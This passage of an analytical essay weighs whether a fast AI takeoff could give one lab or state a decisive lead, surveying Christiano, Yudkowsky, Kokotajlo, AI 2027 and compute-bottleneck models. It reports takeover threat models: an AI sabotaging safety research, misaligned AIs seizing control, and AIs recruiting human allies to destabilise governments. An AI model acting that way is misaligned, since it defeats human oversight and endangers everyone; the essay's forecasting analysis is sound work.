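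His examples from business and engineering have a similar weakness. As he points out, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not planes that flew 80 percent slower than the Flyer, and no cryptocurrency had a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. But the first powered flights lasted less than a minute, and by the time aircraft mattered in war, several countries had them. Bitcoin also had very few users at first. Crossing the threshold made later success possible, but others had years to respond.

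Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind systems that brought sudden improvements in playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano replied that large jumps are easier in areas where nobody has spent much money. He expected the AI industry to have invested trillions of dollars before takeoff, leaving fewer easy gains for one company to find. Neither system gave DeepMind an increase in power comparable to the improvement in performance. Yudkowsky himself said that AlphaFold had not much affected the real world, because bureaucracy was a bigger obstacle to new vaccines than design was.

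The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is harder to dismiss. Our brains are similar, but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answered that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, while engineers will try to make every early AI as useful as possible. Yudkowsky thought the example still proved that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities at once. I think both are right. But unlike chimpanzees, a rival laboratory would be following the same path as the leader. If it is six months behind, it should reach the same threshold about six months after the leader, unless the leader stops it.

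The atomic bomb is probably the best historical match, because it combined a technical threshold with a sudden change in military power. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years and did not use it to take over the world.

### Does smooth progress count against a late jump?

In the same conversation, Christiano predicted that "crappy coding assistants" would give way to slightly less crappy ones, and that these assistants would greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. Yudkowsky expected more jumps. So far, Christiano's description looks more accurate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that the gain over working without AI was doubling every five months.

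Some people who expect a fast takeoff think this smoothness is nearly irrelevant. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion about whether newer reasoning models implied a slower takeoff, one participant wrote that nobody had expected the sudden part to start until AI was good enough to do AI research and improve itself. The participant found the smoothness before that point "mildly surprising" but said that most of the debate was not about it.

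This reply is good but limited. The feedback loop should be weak while people still do many of the research tasks, so we would expect steady progress during those years whether or not a burst comes later.

The reply also means that the years of smooth progress are no evidence *for* a late jump. The reply will become less convincing as AI takes over more of the research. If AI were doing nearly all of it and progress had still hardly sped up, believers in a late window could no longer say that it was too early to test their view.

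The same participant thought Christiano's test would probably fail, and would have bet on this at two to one. AI was improving much faster than it was adding to the economy, so very powerful AI might arrive before output had doubled over four years. AI could then improve gradually in the laboratory and still reach a world that had barely adapted to it, which would help a late leader. Others replied that AI would at least be widely used before it could improve itself, and that this might prevent the first self-improving AI from gaining a decisive advantage.

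### *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*

Two forecasts brought the idea of a late window to a much larger audience. *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to make a decade of progress in AI software in a year or less, and thought that a lead of a year or two, or perhaps only months, could then be militarily decisive. Aschenbrenner compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with much better technology quickly defeated Iraq. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to protect its AI secrets so that it would have this advantage and could use some of its lead to work on safety.

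The lead has been smaller than Aschenbrenner expected. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, by another writer, marks as wrong his forecast that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage. It puts the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max about three to six months behind the best proprietary models. It lists as pending his forecasts of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 and a decisive advantage in the 2030s. Three to six months is around the bottom of Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, so the window now depends on progress becoming extremely fast.

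*AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. Lifland retold it to Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain is well ahead until early 2027, when China steals its model. OpenBrain's AI then goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, with China a few months behind. When the company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down.

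The scenario has two endings. If the committee keeps racing, AI systems with their own goals gradually take control, then kill nearly everyone in 2030. If it slows down, the company uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer kind of AI, and this happens to work. Lifland said the authors had tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown but could not make the international politics realistic.

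In both endings, the United States and China make a deal, although at least one side's AI is secretly untrustworthy, and the leader doesn't defeat everyone else by itself. OpenBrain's lead mostly gives it a few months to be careful. Lifland thinks a fast takeoff could include a "lock-in moment", when one actor could take over the world, but he said a group of governments and companies might hold that power instead.

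The scenario also assumes much of the lead it describes, because it includes only one important American company. Lifland agreed that close competition could change the outcome. Such competition would probably shrink the gap between what a company's private AI could do and what everyone else had seen, which in the scenario is often at least a few months.

The authors have changed their forecasts several times:

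- **Dates.** When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task was 2028. It later moved to about 2030, partly because the authors found that their model had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for fully automated coding forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.
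- **Pace so far.** AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that real progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised this to between 70 and 90 percent.
- **Length of takeoff.** Kokotajlo's median time from automated coding to superintelligence was about one year in the grading report, and Lifland's was about two. Lifland told Filan that there was roughly a one-in-five chance of its taking more than ten years. The later update made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model had left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with new methods.
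- **China.** The update found a gap of about four months on one combined measure of AI ability. The authors suspected that the true gap was larger, since they doubted that China had anything as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They also thought that China had not yet united its AI projects as it does in the scenario.

These revisions don't change the basic argument, but they make the window less certain. A four-month lead covers a third of a one-year takeoff but only a thirtieth of a ten-year one.

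### What the view needs

The view depends on the speed-up being large compared with the follower's lag. A tenfold acceleration does little for a leader who is only a week ahead. The view does not depend on a sudden technical breakthrough, an intelligence explosion in 2027, or a company that out-invents the rest of the world.

Most of the acceleration must also come from the leader's own research, and the results must stay private. Otherwise the follower speeds up almost as soon as the leader does, which is the problem Kokotajlo found in his own argument.

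Finally, the leader must be able to turn better AI into power before the follower catches up, which may be the hardest part. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, but the AI systems spend the next two years building robots and factories and do not control everything until about 2030. A rival only a few months behind would have its own superintelligence long before then. To win alone, the leader would need a much faster way to disable or take control of its rivals than building a new economy.

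## The view that rivals would be too close and too strong

Christiano, like Kokotajlo, expects AI progress to speed up late. But he thinks that when one company builds the strongest AI, its rivals will have AI almost as good, so no single company could defeat everyone else.

### A slightly worse AI comes first

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano bases the case on the premises that it is easier to build "a crappier version of something" than the thing itself, and that a crappier general AI would have almost as big an impact. He thought the history of technology mostly supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

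The prospect of profit gives people a reason to build weaker AI first. Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* that if somebody could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could only transform the world. Its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. By the same logic, someone would have built a still weaker AI before that. He expected AI that made the world economy grow by 50 percent a year to arrive some years before AI that made it grow by 100 percent.

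The strongest AI therefore arrives in a world that is already powerful. Christiano granted that even the weaker AI that came before it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018. But nobody will get to use it against the world of 2018. He thought that once AI was changing the world this quickly, being 12 months ahead would be as hard as having airplanes 30 years early.

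Kokotajlo used a similar exchange rate to argue that, because leads of about a year are common, advantages worth 30 years will become common too. Christiano instead concluded that leads of a year will become rare, because nobody gets a 30-year advantage. Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his own argument, which moved him some way toward Christiano's position.

But Christiano's two premises don't establish his conclusion on their own, because they are about successive AI systems and the conclusion is about rival owners. A slightly worse AI could come first and still belong to the same company. To complete the argument, Christiano appeals to competition, saying that if AI is obviously profitable, several companies will be working on every promising method.

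Yudkowsky objected that this assumes a world without secrets. Somebody might spend a billion dollars on the method that leads to general AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it, even if the industry was spending far more on other things. The Wright brothers accounted for very little of the spending on better transportation. He pointed out that even in chip manufacturing, where competitors invest billions in the same known direction, the Taiwanese company TSMC had an advantage that nobody else shared.

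So far, AI looks more like Christiano's picture. A gap of a few months between the best American and Chinese models would be hard to explain if one company had found a valuable method that nobody else was trying. But a company could still find such a method later, especially if its own AI systems were searching for it.

### What a careful leader could do

This is why Christiano thought that a group which restricted its AI for safety could take no pivotal action. If nobody else had anything close, the group could limit its AI to, say, a few well-understood engineering tasks and might still do something decisive. But it would fall behind nearly equal rivals who accepted no such limits. It would have to persuade them to be careful too, or find safety measures that barely reduce performance.

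Whether this still holds during a late speed-up depends on the kind of caution. In the invented example from the first section, the follower was three months behind, decisive action required a margin of more than ten units, and the leader's margin rose from three to thirty. Suppose restrictions on what the AI may do reduce the leader's useful capability by five units. In the gradual phase, this puts the leader two units behind its rival, as Christiano feared. During the speed-up, the margin still reaches 25, and the window for decisive action lasts a bit more than six months instead of seven.

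Now suppose the leader slows its AI research for safety, so that its pace rises to only three units a month instead of ten. After three months its margin is nine units, and then the follower reaches the threshold and starts its own burst. If the follower is less careful, the margin shrinks from there and the window never opens. So a late speed-up could open the window for a leader that restricts how it uses its AI, but not for one that gives up most of the speed.

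A gradual takeoff also makes a pivotal act hard to plan. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a commenter, Raemon, who found Christiano's world potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's for this reason. Weaker AI might change which actions were possible, so someone planning such an act years ahead could not assume that the strategic situation would stay roughly the same.

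Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw advantages in the same balance. They thought a slower takeoff could give competitors time to catch up, which would probably preserve something closer to the existing balance of power in the short term. That would leave more time for safety work and make the outcome depend less on whether one particular AI turned treacherous. But they thought it was unclear whether having several powerful AI projects would be better overall.

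### Would the others gang up on the leader?

Even if the leader is ahead of each rival, it might not be ahead of all of them combined. The argument Kokotajlo set out to answer in 2019 included the claim that coalitions would form to offset the leader's technological advantage.

He replied in the comments on his post that such a coalition would be hard to form and harder to run. It would have to stop the leader from using its members' discoveries, or the leader would benefit from their research as well as its own. That would take something close to a worldwide embargo, and a coalition with enough political power for an embargo could annex the leader or shut it down instead. A large coalition also has many members who might leak or sell its secrets, and to prevent this it would probably have to put a few people in charge.

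Kokotajlo added that the second through tenth most powerful states could usually defeat the most powerful one if they combined, but that they usually don't combine. He expected some AI projects to ally with one another, but thought the result would be two or three coalitions of almost equal strength.

Christiano asked why the coalition would need to be a special organization. He expected it to look much like the world economy, in which companies sell one another their technology and spend the proceeds on developing more. A project that refused to sell would have less money than its competitors and would fall behind in computing power. A project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and he thought "coalition of states" would be a better name for it.

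Kokotajlo replied that a government could support a secretive project for longer than investors could, by taxing everyone else's AI profits. Another commenter thought a leading company could both earn revenue and keep its secrets by selling access to its AI without revealing how the AI worked, as Google does with its search engine.

They disagreed less by the end of the exchange. Christiano said it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to get far enough ahead technologically to win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less and less time as progress sped up. His argument is therefore mostly against a company winning alone, and is weaker if the United States or China backs the company.

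Kokotajlo's two or three blocs also do little to help a lone winner, if they really are almost equal in strength. But they do make the balance more fragile, because with only two blocs it depends entirely on how far one is ahead of the other, whereas among ten independent companies someone is probably close behind the leader.

Coalitions also take time. European states formed seven of them against France between 1792 and 1815 before they finally defeated Napoleon. A coalition that began to form only when the leader's AI took off would have just months to organize, so one that mattered would probably have to exist already.

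### When only the leader has passed the threshold

Followers should reach the same speed-up as the leader, but later. In the meantime, is their AI still "nearly as good"?

At Davidson and Houlden's median values, a year of fully automated research produces roughly four years' worth of ordinary progress. If the follower is four months behind and nothing leaks, the leader will therefore be about 16 months of ordinary progress past the threshold when the follower reaches it.

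If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months at the ordinary pace, as METR's measurements suggest, a four-month gap means that the leader's AI can handle tasks roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long as the follower's. A 16-month gap means tasks roughly 5 to 16 times as long. "Nearly as good" is a fair description of the first gap but not of the second. If ten years of progress fit into one, as happened in about a fifth of the simulations, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at the ordinary pace, or about the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

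This calculation overstates the leader's advantage, because it assumes the follower's research does not speed up until the follower reaches the threshold. Christiano would say that the follower's research is already speeding up too. He told Yudkowsky in 2021 that if some AI could run away in a day, then years earlier there was an AI that could have run away in a month, and the earlier one would have done it first. The runaway would therefore start with weaker systems and move more slowly, giving others more time to follow.

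The table of automated research tasks in the second section shows how much difference this makes. Suppose two laboratories have equal amounts of AI labor, but the leader has automated 99 percent of its research tasks and the follower 90 percent. With some substitution between tasks, the leader's research output is about 4.6 times the follower's. If λ is 0.6, meaning that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, the leader's software improves about 2.5 times as fast. If tasks must instead be done in fixed proportions, it improves about four times as fast. The leader would still pull away, but much more slowly than from a rival that AI was not yet helping.

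So it matters how long the last stretch of automation takes compared with the follower's lag. If going from 90 to 99 percent takes a year, a follower four months behind is well into its own speed-up when the leader finishes. If it takes a month, the follower hasn't started that stretch when the leader finishes, and the "nearly as good" premise fails for a while, even though every AI was only slightly better than the one before.

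Christiano named some conditions under which he would expect more sudden progress. One was that people might refuse or be unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely in that case. He also said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the industry went from having spent $100 billion on research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

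### Will the world have changed enough by then?

In Christiano's view, rivals would be strong as well as close, because years of weaker AI would already have transformed the world. The obvious objection is that AI has improved a great deal without yet causing such a transformation. The LessWrong participant who offered to bet against the four-year test at two to one made this objection in 2024. A commenter in the same discussion went further and predicted that world output would probably not double at all before growth became much faster.

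Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had earlier argued that the test was unlikely to be met because so many things had to go right. Someone has to build AI that can double the world economy but does not lead to superintelligence within four years. Businesses then have to use it in a wide range of industries, and regulators have to let them. Yudkowsky endorsed this account of his view. It implies that the test becomes harder to meet the sooner superintelligence arrives, because weaker AI has less time to spread.

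Christiano has moved in the same direction. In a reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, he said he had originally given a 30 percent chance that takeoff would be fast by his test, and now gave 40 to 50 percent. To estimate the dividing line, he assumed that AI can replace people perfectly, so that world output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, which, with a little human growth, also doubles world output. So takeoff is fast by his test if AI output grows more than about threefold a year.

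He thought it was growing faster than that at the time, but expected several things to slow it down. People and AI are more productive together than separately, computers and factories take time to build, and investment cannot keep rising so steeply. But AI systems might work mostly on AI research, which very few people do, and that could speed growth up.

In 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave the test a 69 percent chance of being met, about four points lower than before Christiano and Yudkowsky's debate, according to Alexander's summary. Short timelines have become more plausible since then.

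Gradualists can reply that narrowly missing the test would not refute them. Christiano put almost all of his probability of a fast takeoff on worlds close to the dividing line, and he gave less than 10 percent to the much more abrupt scenarios Bensinger had described. If AI output grew by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of 3, weaker AI would still come first and many people would still have it.

They can also reply that output is the wrong thing to measure. In 2021, Christiano said that by "things get crazy" he meant, for example, Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip manufacturing expanding massively, and the value of AI companies rising on speculation. The present investment boom fits that description better than the growth figures do.

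Kokotajlo agrees that output is a poor measure, but his reason is a problem for gradualists. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, while growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. If AI followed this pattern, somebody could gain decisive power before anything unusual appeared in the economic statistics. But Europe had several empires, which spent much of the period fighting one another.

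The two halves of Christiano's view therefore depend on different facts. If several companies have AI within a few months of one another, they are close rivals whatever happens to world output. But if AI has barely spread beyond those companies, then armies, governments and power grids may be little stronger than they are today, and the leader would need a smaller margin over them. A failed four-year test would be evidence against "too strong" but would say little about "too close". (Whether AI in wide use would actually help the defenders is a separate matter.)

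### Christiano's warnings in 2026

Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the remark at length, and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported it for *Forbes Australia* as a three-year alarm bell. By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

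Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The second number is higher because an AI might be able to overthrow the government and not do it.

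These forecasts are about how soon AI becomes dangerous, and they do not mean that Christiano has adopted Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. He already thought in 2018 that the whole process might take only a few years. If superintelligence arrived within a year and output then grew explosively, his four-year test would almost certainly fail, but he had already given close to even odds that it would fail.

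An AI takeover also doesn't require one company to be far ahead. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano thinks an AI could recruit human allies and play off people with conflicting goals against one another. There would be many such people in a world of closely matched rivals. Even if no company or state could defeat the others, all of them could still lose control.

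Christiano also wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he told Patel, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their AI going wrong. Such a pause could make the later speed-up more sudden, a side effect he described in 2021. If companies kept improving AI during the pause by adding chips, they would return to algorithm research with much more capable AI than they had when they stopped.

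## The view that the speed-up will be too mild to matter

Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree about who would gain from a late speed-up, but both expect one. Other researchers doubt that it will be sharp enough to matter. They agree that AI will do more and more of the research and that this will speed up progress somewhat. But they expect the work to run into limits that extra researchers can't remove. If they are right, the leader's advantage of a few months would never become a large one.

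Chan and colleagues list the main limits on the speed-up. One is that good ideas get harder to find, which r already accounts for. The others are computing power for experiments, tasks AI can't do, a shortage of training data, and training runs that take months.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. A laboratory that added millions of AI researchers without buying more chips would have far fewer chips per researcher. The extra researchers might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

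Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if σ is below 1, the shortage caps what extra labor can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software alone could keep accelerating in each case. The table shows their conditions alongside an illustration of the immediate speed-up, which assumes 900 times as much research labor (as in Davidson and Houlden's model), equal weights for labor and computing power, and λ = 0.6.

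| How well labor replaces computing power | Immediate pace of software progress | When software alone keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 30 times as fast | If λ > β |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times as fast | If λ > 2β |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.5 times as fast | Only if ideas get easier to find |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | No change | Only if ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu think it implausible that ideas get easier to find as software improves, because if they did, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. The skeptic's case therefore depends on the lower half of the table.

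They tested which row is right by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other. This method gave the estimate of 2.58 in the top row.

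But the leading models also grew enormously during those years. If researchers can learn what works at the frontier only by testing it on models of nearly that size, their progress depends on how many such tests a company can afford. The price of each test rose faster than wages, even though chips got cheaper, and companies paid it instead of hiring more researchers to replace the tests. On this version of the calculation, σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would add nothing. Better algorithms would not help either, because they make experiments and full-scale training cheaper in the same proportion.

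The second estimate rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training computing power on both sides of the equation they fitted, so it is not very impressive that the equation explains 98 percent of the variation. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate uses better data, but if it were the right one, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed the answer completely.

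Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. But where σ is below 1, an explosion would be possible only if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, since a one-time gain would not be enough.

People who work on AI seem to think computing power matters less than the pessimistic estimate implies. Forethought reports that researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected to be only 40 percent slower with a tenth of the computing power. According to an estimate based partly on those answers, abundant AI labor would make software progress 21 times as fast.

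Another common reply relies on an invalid inference from a thought experiment. The argument is that progress would surely slow down a lot if the leading companies had a tenth as many researchers, so having many more should speed it up a lot. But extra researchers would have no extra chips to work with, which limits the gain, while losing researchers would leave existing chips idle. With σ at 0.5 and the other assumptions in the table, cutting the workforce 900-fold would make progress about 39 times slower, while multiplying it by 900 would make progress only 1.5 times faster.

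Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, which is between the two estimates. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say more data is needed. σ may well be the most important unknown in the debate about the speed-up, because it determines whether millions of AI researchers would make progress 30 times as fast or hardly change it.

### Tasks that AI can't do

The tasks left to people also limit the pace, and recent figures from Anthropic give some idea of how much. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026. But in August, AI completed only 26 percent of the company's research and development work with no more than high-level supervision.

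In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output can never exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people could produce alone. Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If we treat Anthropic's 26 percent as α, the maximum is about 2.2 times, however many AIs the company runs. This could explain why AI can write most of the code without causing an explosion. But the same share was 1 percent in March, five months earlier, and at 80 percent the maximum would be about 60 times. The limit is tight now, but it could loosen quickly.

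Skeptics expect the remaining tasks to be much harder. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked answers. Most tests of automated AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers "unambiguously". Chan and colleagues, however, cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops can be less strict than the main conference, so the two results are compatible.

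Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, although people often assume that choosing what to work on will be the last task they give up. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. If a laboratory's AIs can't learn on the job as a new employee does, people will have to keep stepping in.

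### Scarce data

AI learned most of what it knows from the internet and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, the internet will probably not provide enough new material to sustain even today's pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, AI systems now get around this by trying problems and learning from whether they succeed. This partly works for AI research too, since an agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result. Biology is harder, because the feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

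So a shortage of data may not stop the feedback loop, but it could make AI's abilities uneven. AI could become superhuman at programming, mathematics and AI research while remaining mediocre at subjects where nobody can quickly check an answer. How much this would hamper a leader depends on what the leader wants to do. For example, attacking computer networks draws on the skills that would improve fastest, but judging how a foreign government will respond to the attack draws on skills that would improve more slowly.

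### Training runs and the length of the loop

Leading training runs can take three months or more, which allows about four a year. This limits how often a company can train a new model, but not how much better each model can be. To make five years' progress in one year, each of the four models would have to be 15 months' progress ahead of the last. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate 15 months' progress is equivalent to an 18-fold increase. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much further companies could get by improving a model between training runs.

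Ord studies how the length of the loop affects the mathematics of an explosion. In many models of automated research, AI becomes infinitely capable on a particular date. Hardly anyone believes this literally, but it encourages people to think of an explosion as a nearly vertical line on a graph. Ord shows that a vertical rise is much harder to produce than these models imply.

Let A be AI capability, and let its rate of growth depend on its current level:

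dA/dt = f(A).

A small improvement dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to get from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral is finite, capability becomes infinite on a definite date. With f(A) = A², for example, the integral is 1/A₀. With f(A) = A, which gives ordinary exponential growth, the integral is infinite, so capability remains finite at all times.

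Economists usually assume that f(A) is a power of A. In that case, all growth faster than exponential leads to infinity in finite time. But Ord points out that other functions behave differently, and uses the example

dA/dt = A log A.

The proportional growth rate is now log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Writing u for log A gives du/dt = u, which means that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. The solution is

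A(t) = A₀^(e^t).

This is enormous for large t but always finite.

For example, suppose A goes from 10 to 100 in the first year. If growth is proportional to A log A, it reaches 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three and 10 quadrillion after four. If growth is proportional to A², it becomes infinite less than six weeks into the second year.

Growth proportional to A log A could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. Ord admits that this is a rather special case, and that a small penalty for duplicated work or harder ideas would be enough to prevent it. But growth that is faster than exponential and never vertical becomes the normal case when progress comes in rounds, as it does here because an AI must be finished before it can help design its successor.

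Suppose each round adds A² to capability A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million, but it is still finite after any finite number of rounds. If every round takes three months, there are only 20 rounds in five years, so a vertical rise is impossible.

A vertical rise requires the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. If Tₙ is the length of the *n*th round, which Ord calls the *generation time*, A becomes infinite on a definite date only if the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and A grows without bound. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, for a total of four years. On this schedule, adding one unit to A per round would be enough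 for a vertical rise. But if the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total is infinite and the vertical rise never comes, no matter how much each round adds.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. It already takes an AI only seconds to rewrite the software that manages its own work, but the gains from this are limited if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a replacement for today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI shortens generation times, settle into a very fast exponential when they can't get any shorter, and level off as AI approaches some limit.

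The result also means that estimates of r from a few years of measurements can't settle whether an explosion will happen, because whether the integral is finite depends on how f(A) behaves at all higher values of A.

Ord still takes the dangers of automated research seriously. To act decisively, a leader needs only a large enough margin over its rivals, and progress doesn't have to become infinite to produce one. Ord notes that running the same history ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress each year, and that automated research would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind.

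### The slower of efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's October 2026 model, which treats efficiency and capability separately, supports a milder forecast in another way. Suppose that efficiency grows in proportion to A^η as the technology level A rises, and that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). The returns to research effort are then

- λη/β for efficiency, and
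- λμ/((1−σ)β) for capability.

In the long run, the pace depends on whichever of efficiency and capability grows more slowly, so looking at only one makes an explosion seem more likely than it is. Efficiency grew fast enough in 56 percent of Tadepalli's simulations and capability in 85 percent, but both did in only 49 percent.

Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 percent of simulations, and its rate of improvement is not well known. Tadepalli gets the central estimate of 1.07 by dividing efficiency's annual growth rate, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86. The 0.92 combines four estimates. One, 1.17, comes from the falling price of getting a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after subtracting the effect of better hardware. Two others, 0.99 and 0.92, come from the falling cost of training language and vision models.

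The fourth estimate, only 0.09, comes from researchers who retrained older kinds of models with and without particular improvements. They found that most of the gains since 2012 depended on using more computing power. If the estimate were right, the returns to efficiency would be about 0.1, and software could not improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips. It is probably too low for this purpose, because an improvement that helps only at large scale can still help a company that already has a huge stock of chips. But the finding gives skeptics a good reason to distrust forecasts based on years when computing power was growing quickly.

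At the central estimates, lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6 percent would be enough to prevent an explosion, but the difference would take a long time to show. A tenfold increase in cumulative research effort eventually raises the growth rate by about 17 percent if the returns are 1.07, and lowers it by about 2 percent if they are 0.99. A leader in the first year of automated research could hardly tell which case it was in.

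Tadepalli warns against treating 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The model omits computing power for experiments, and including it could make an explosion less likely. The model also counts better-than-human research judgment only as a gain in efficiency, which leaves out one way other forecasters expect progress to become very fast.

### Slow institutions and later dates

Kapoor and colleagues think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organizations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly. But even if AI makes drug discovery much faster, for example, patients will still wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues want to speed up the trials, so they don't regard such obstacles as permanent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, had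 already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal, rather than to a separate and possibly superintelligent species.

This is a strong argument against the economy being transformed within months of a breakthrough, but a weaker one against a window for decisive action. Slow institutions would delay a leader that had to build factories or win over officials, but they would also delay the people trying to defend themselves against it. The leader could also have superhuman AI in its own data centers long before any hospital had finished a trial.

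The economist Ege Erdil, who used to work at Epoch AI, expects the automation of work to take longer than many AI forecasters do. In a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed the view that artificial general intelligence would take another three decades. Full automation may not mean quite the same thing as artificial general intelligence, but the expected date seems to have become more than ten years earlier.

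These forecasts are mostly about when the speed-up will come. A speed-up in 2038 could be as sharp as one in 2028, or even sharper, since the world would have many more chips by then, although followers would have had longer to prepare. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

According to Forethought, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that an explosion driven by software alone was unlikely to improve algorithms more than tenfold. At recent rates, a tenfold improvement equals about one year of overall AI progress. Forethought expects an explosion to improve algorithms by at least several factors of ten.

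### How mild is mild enough?

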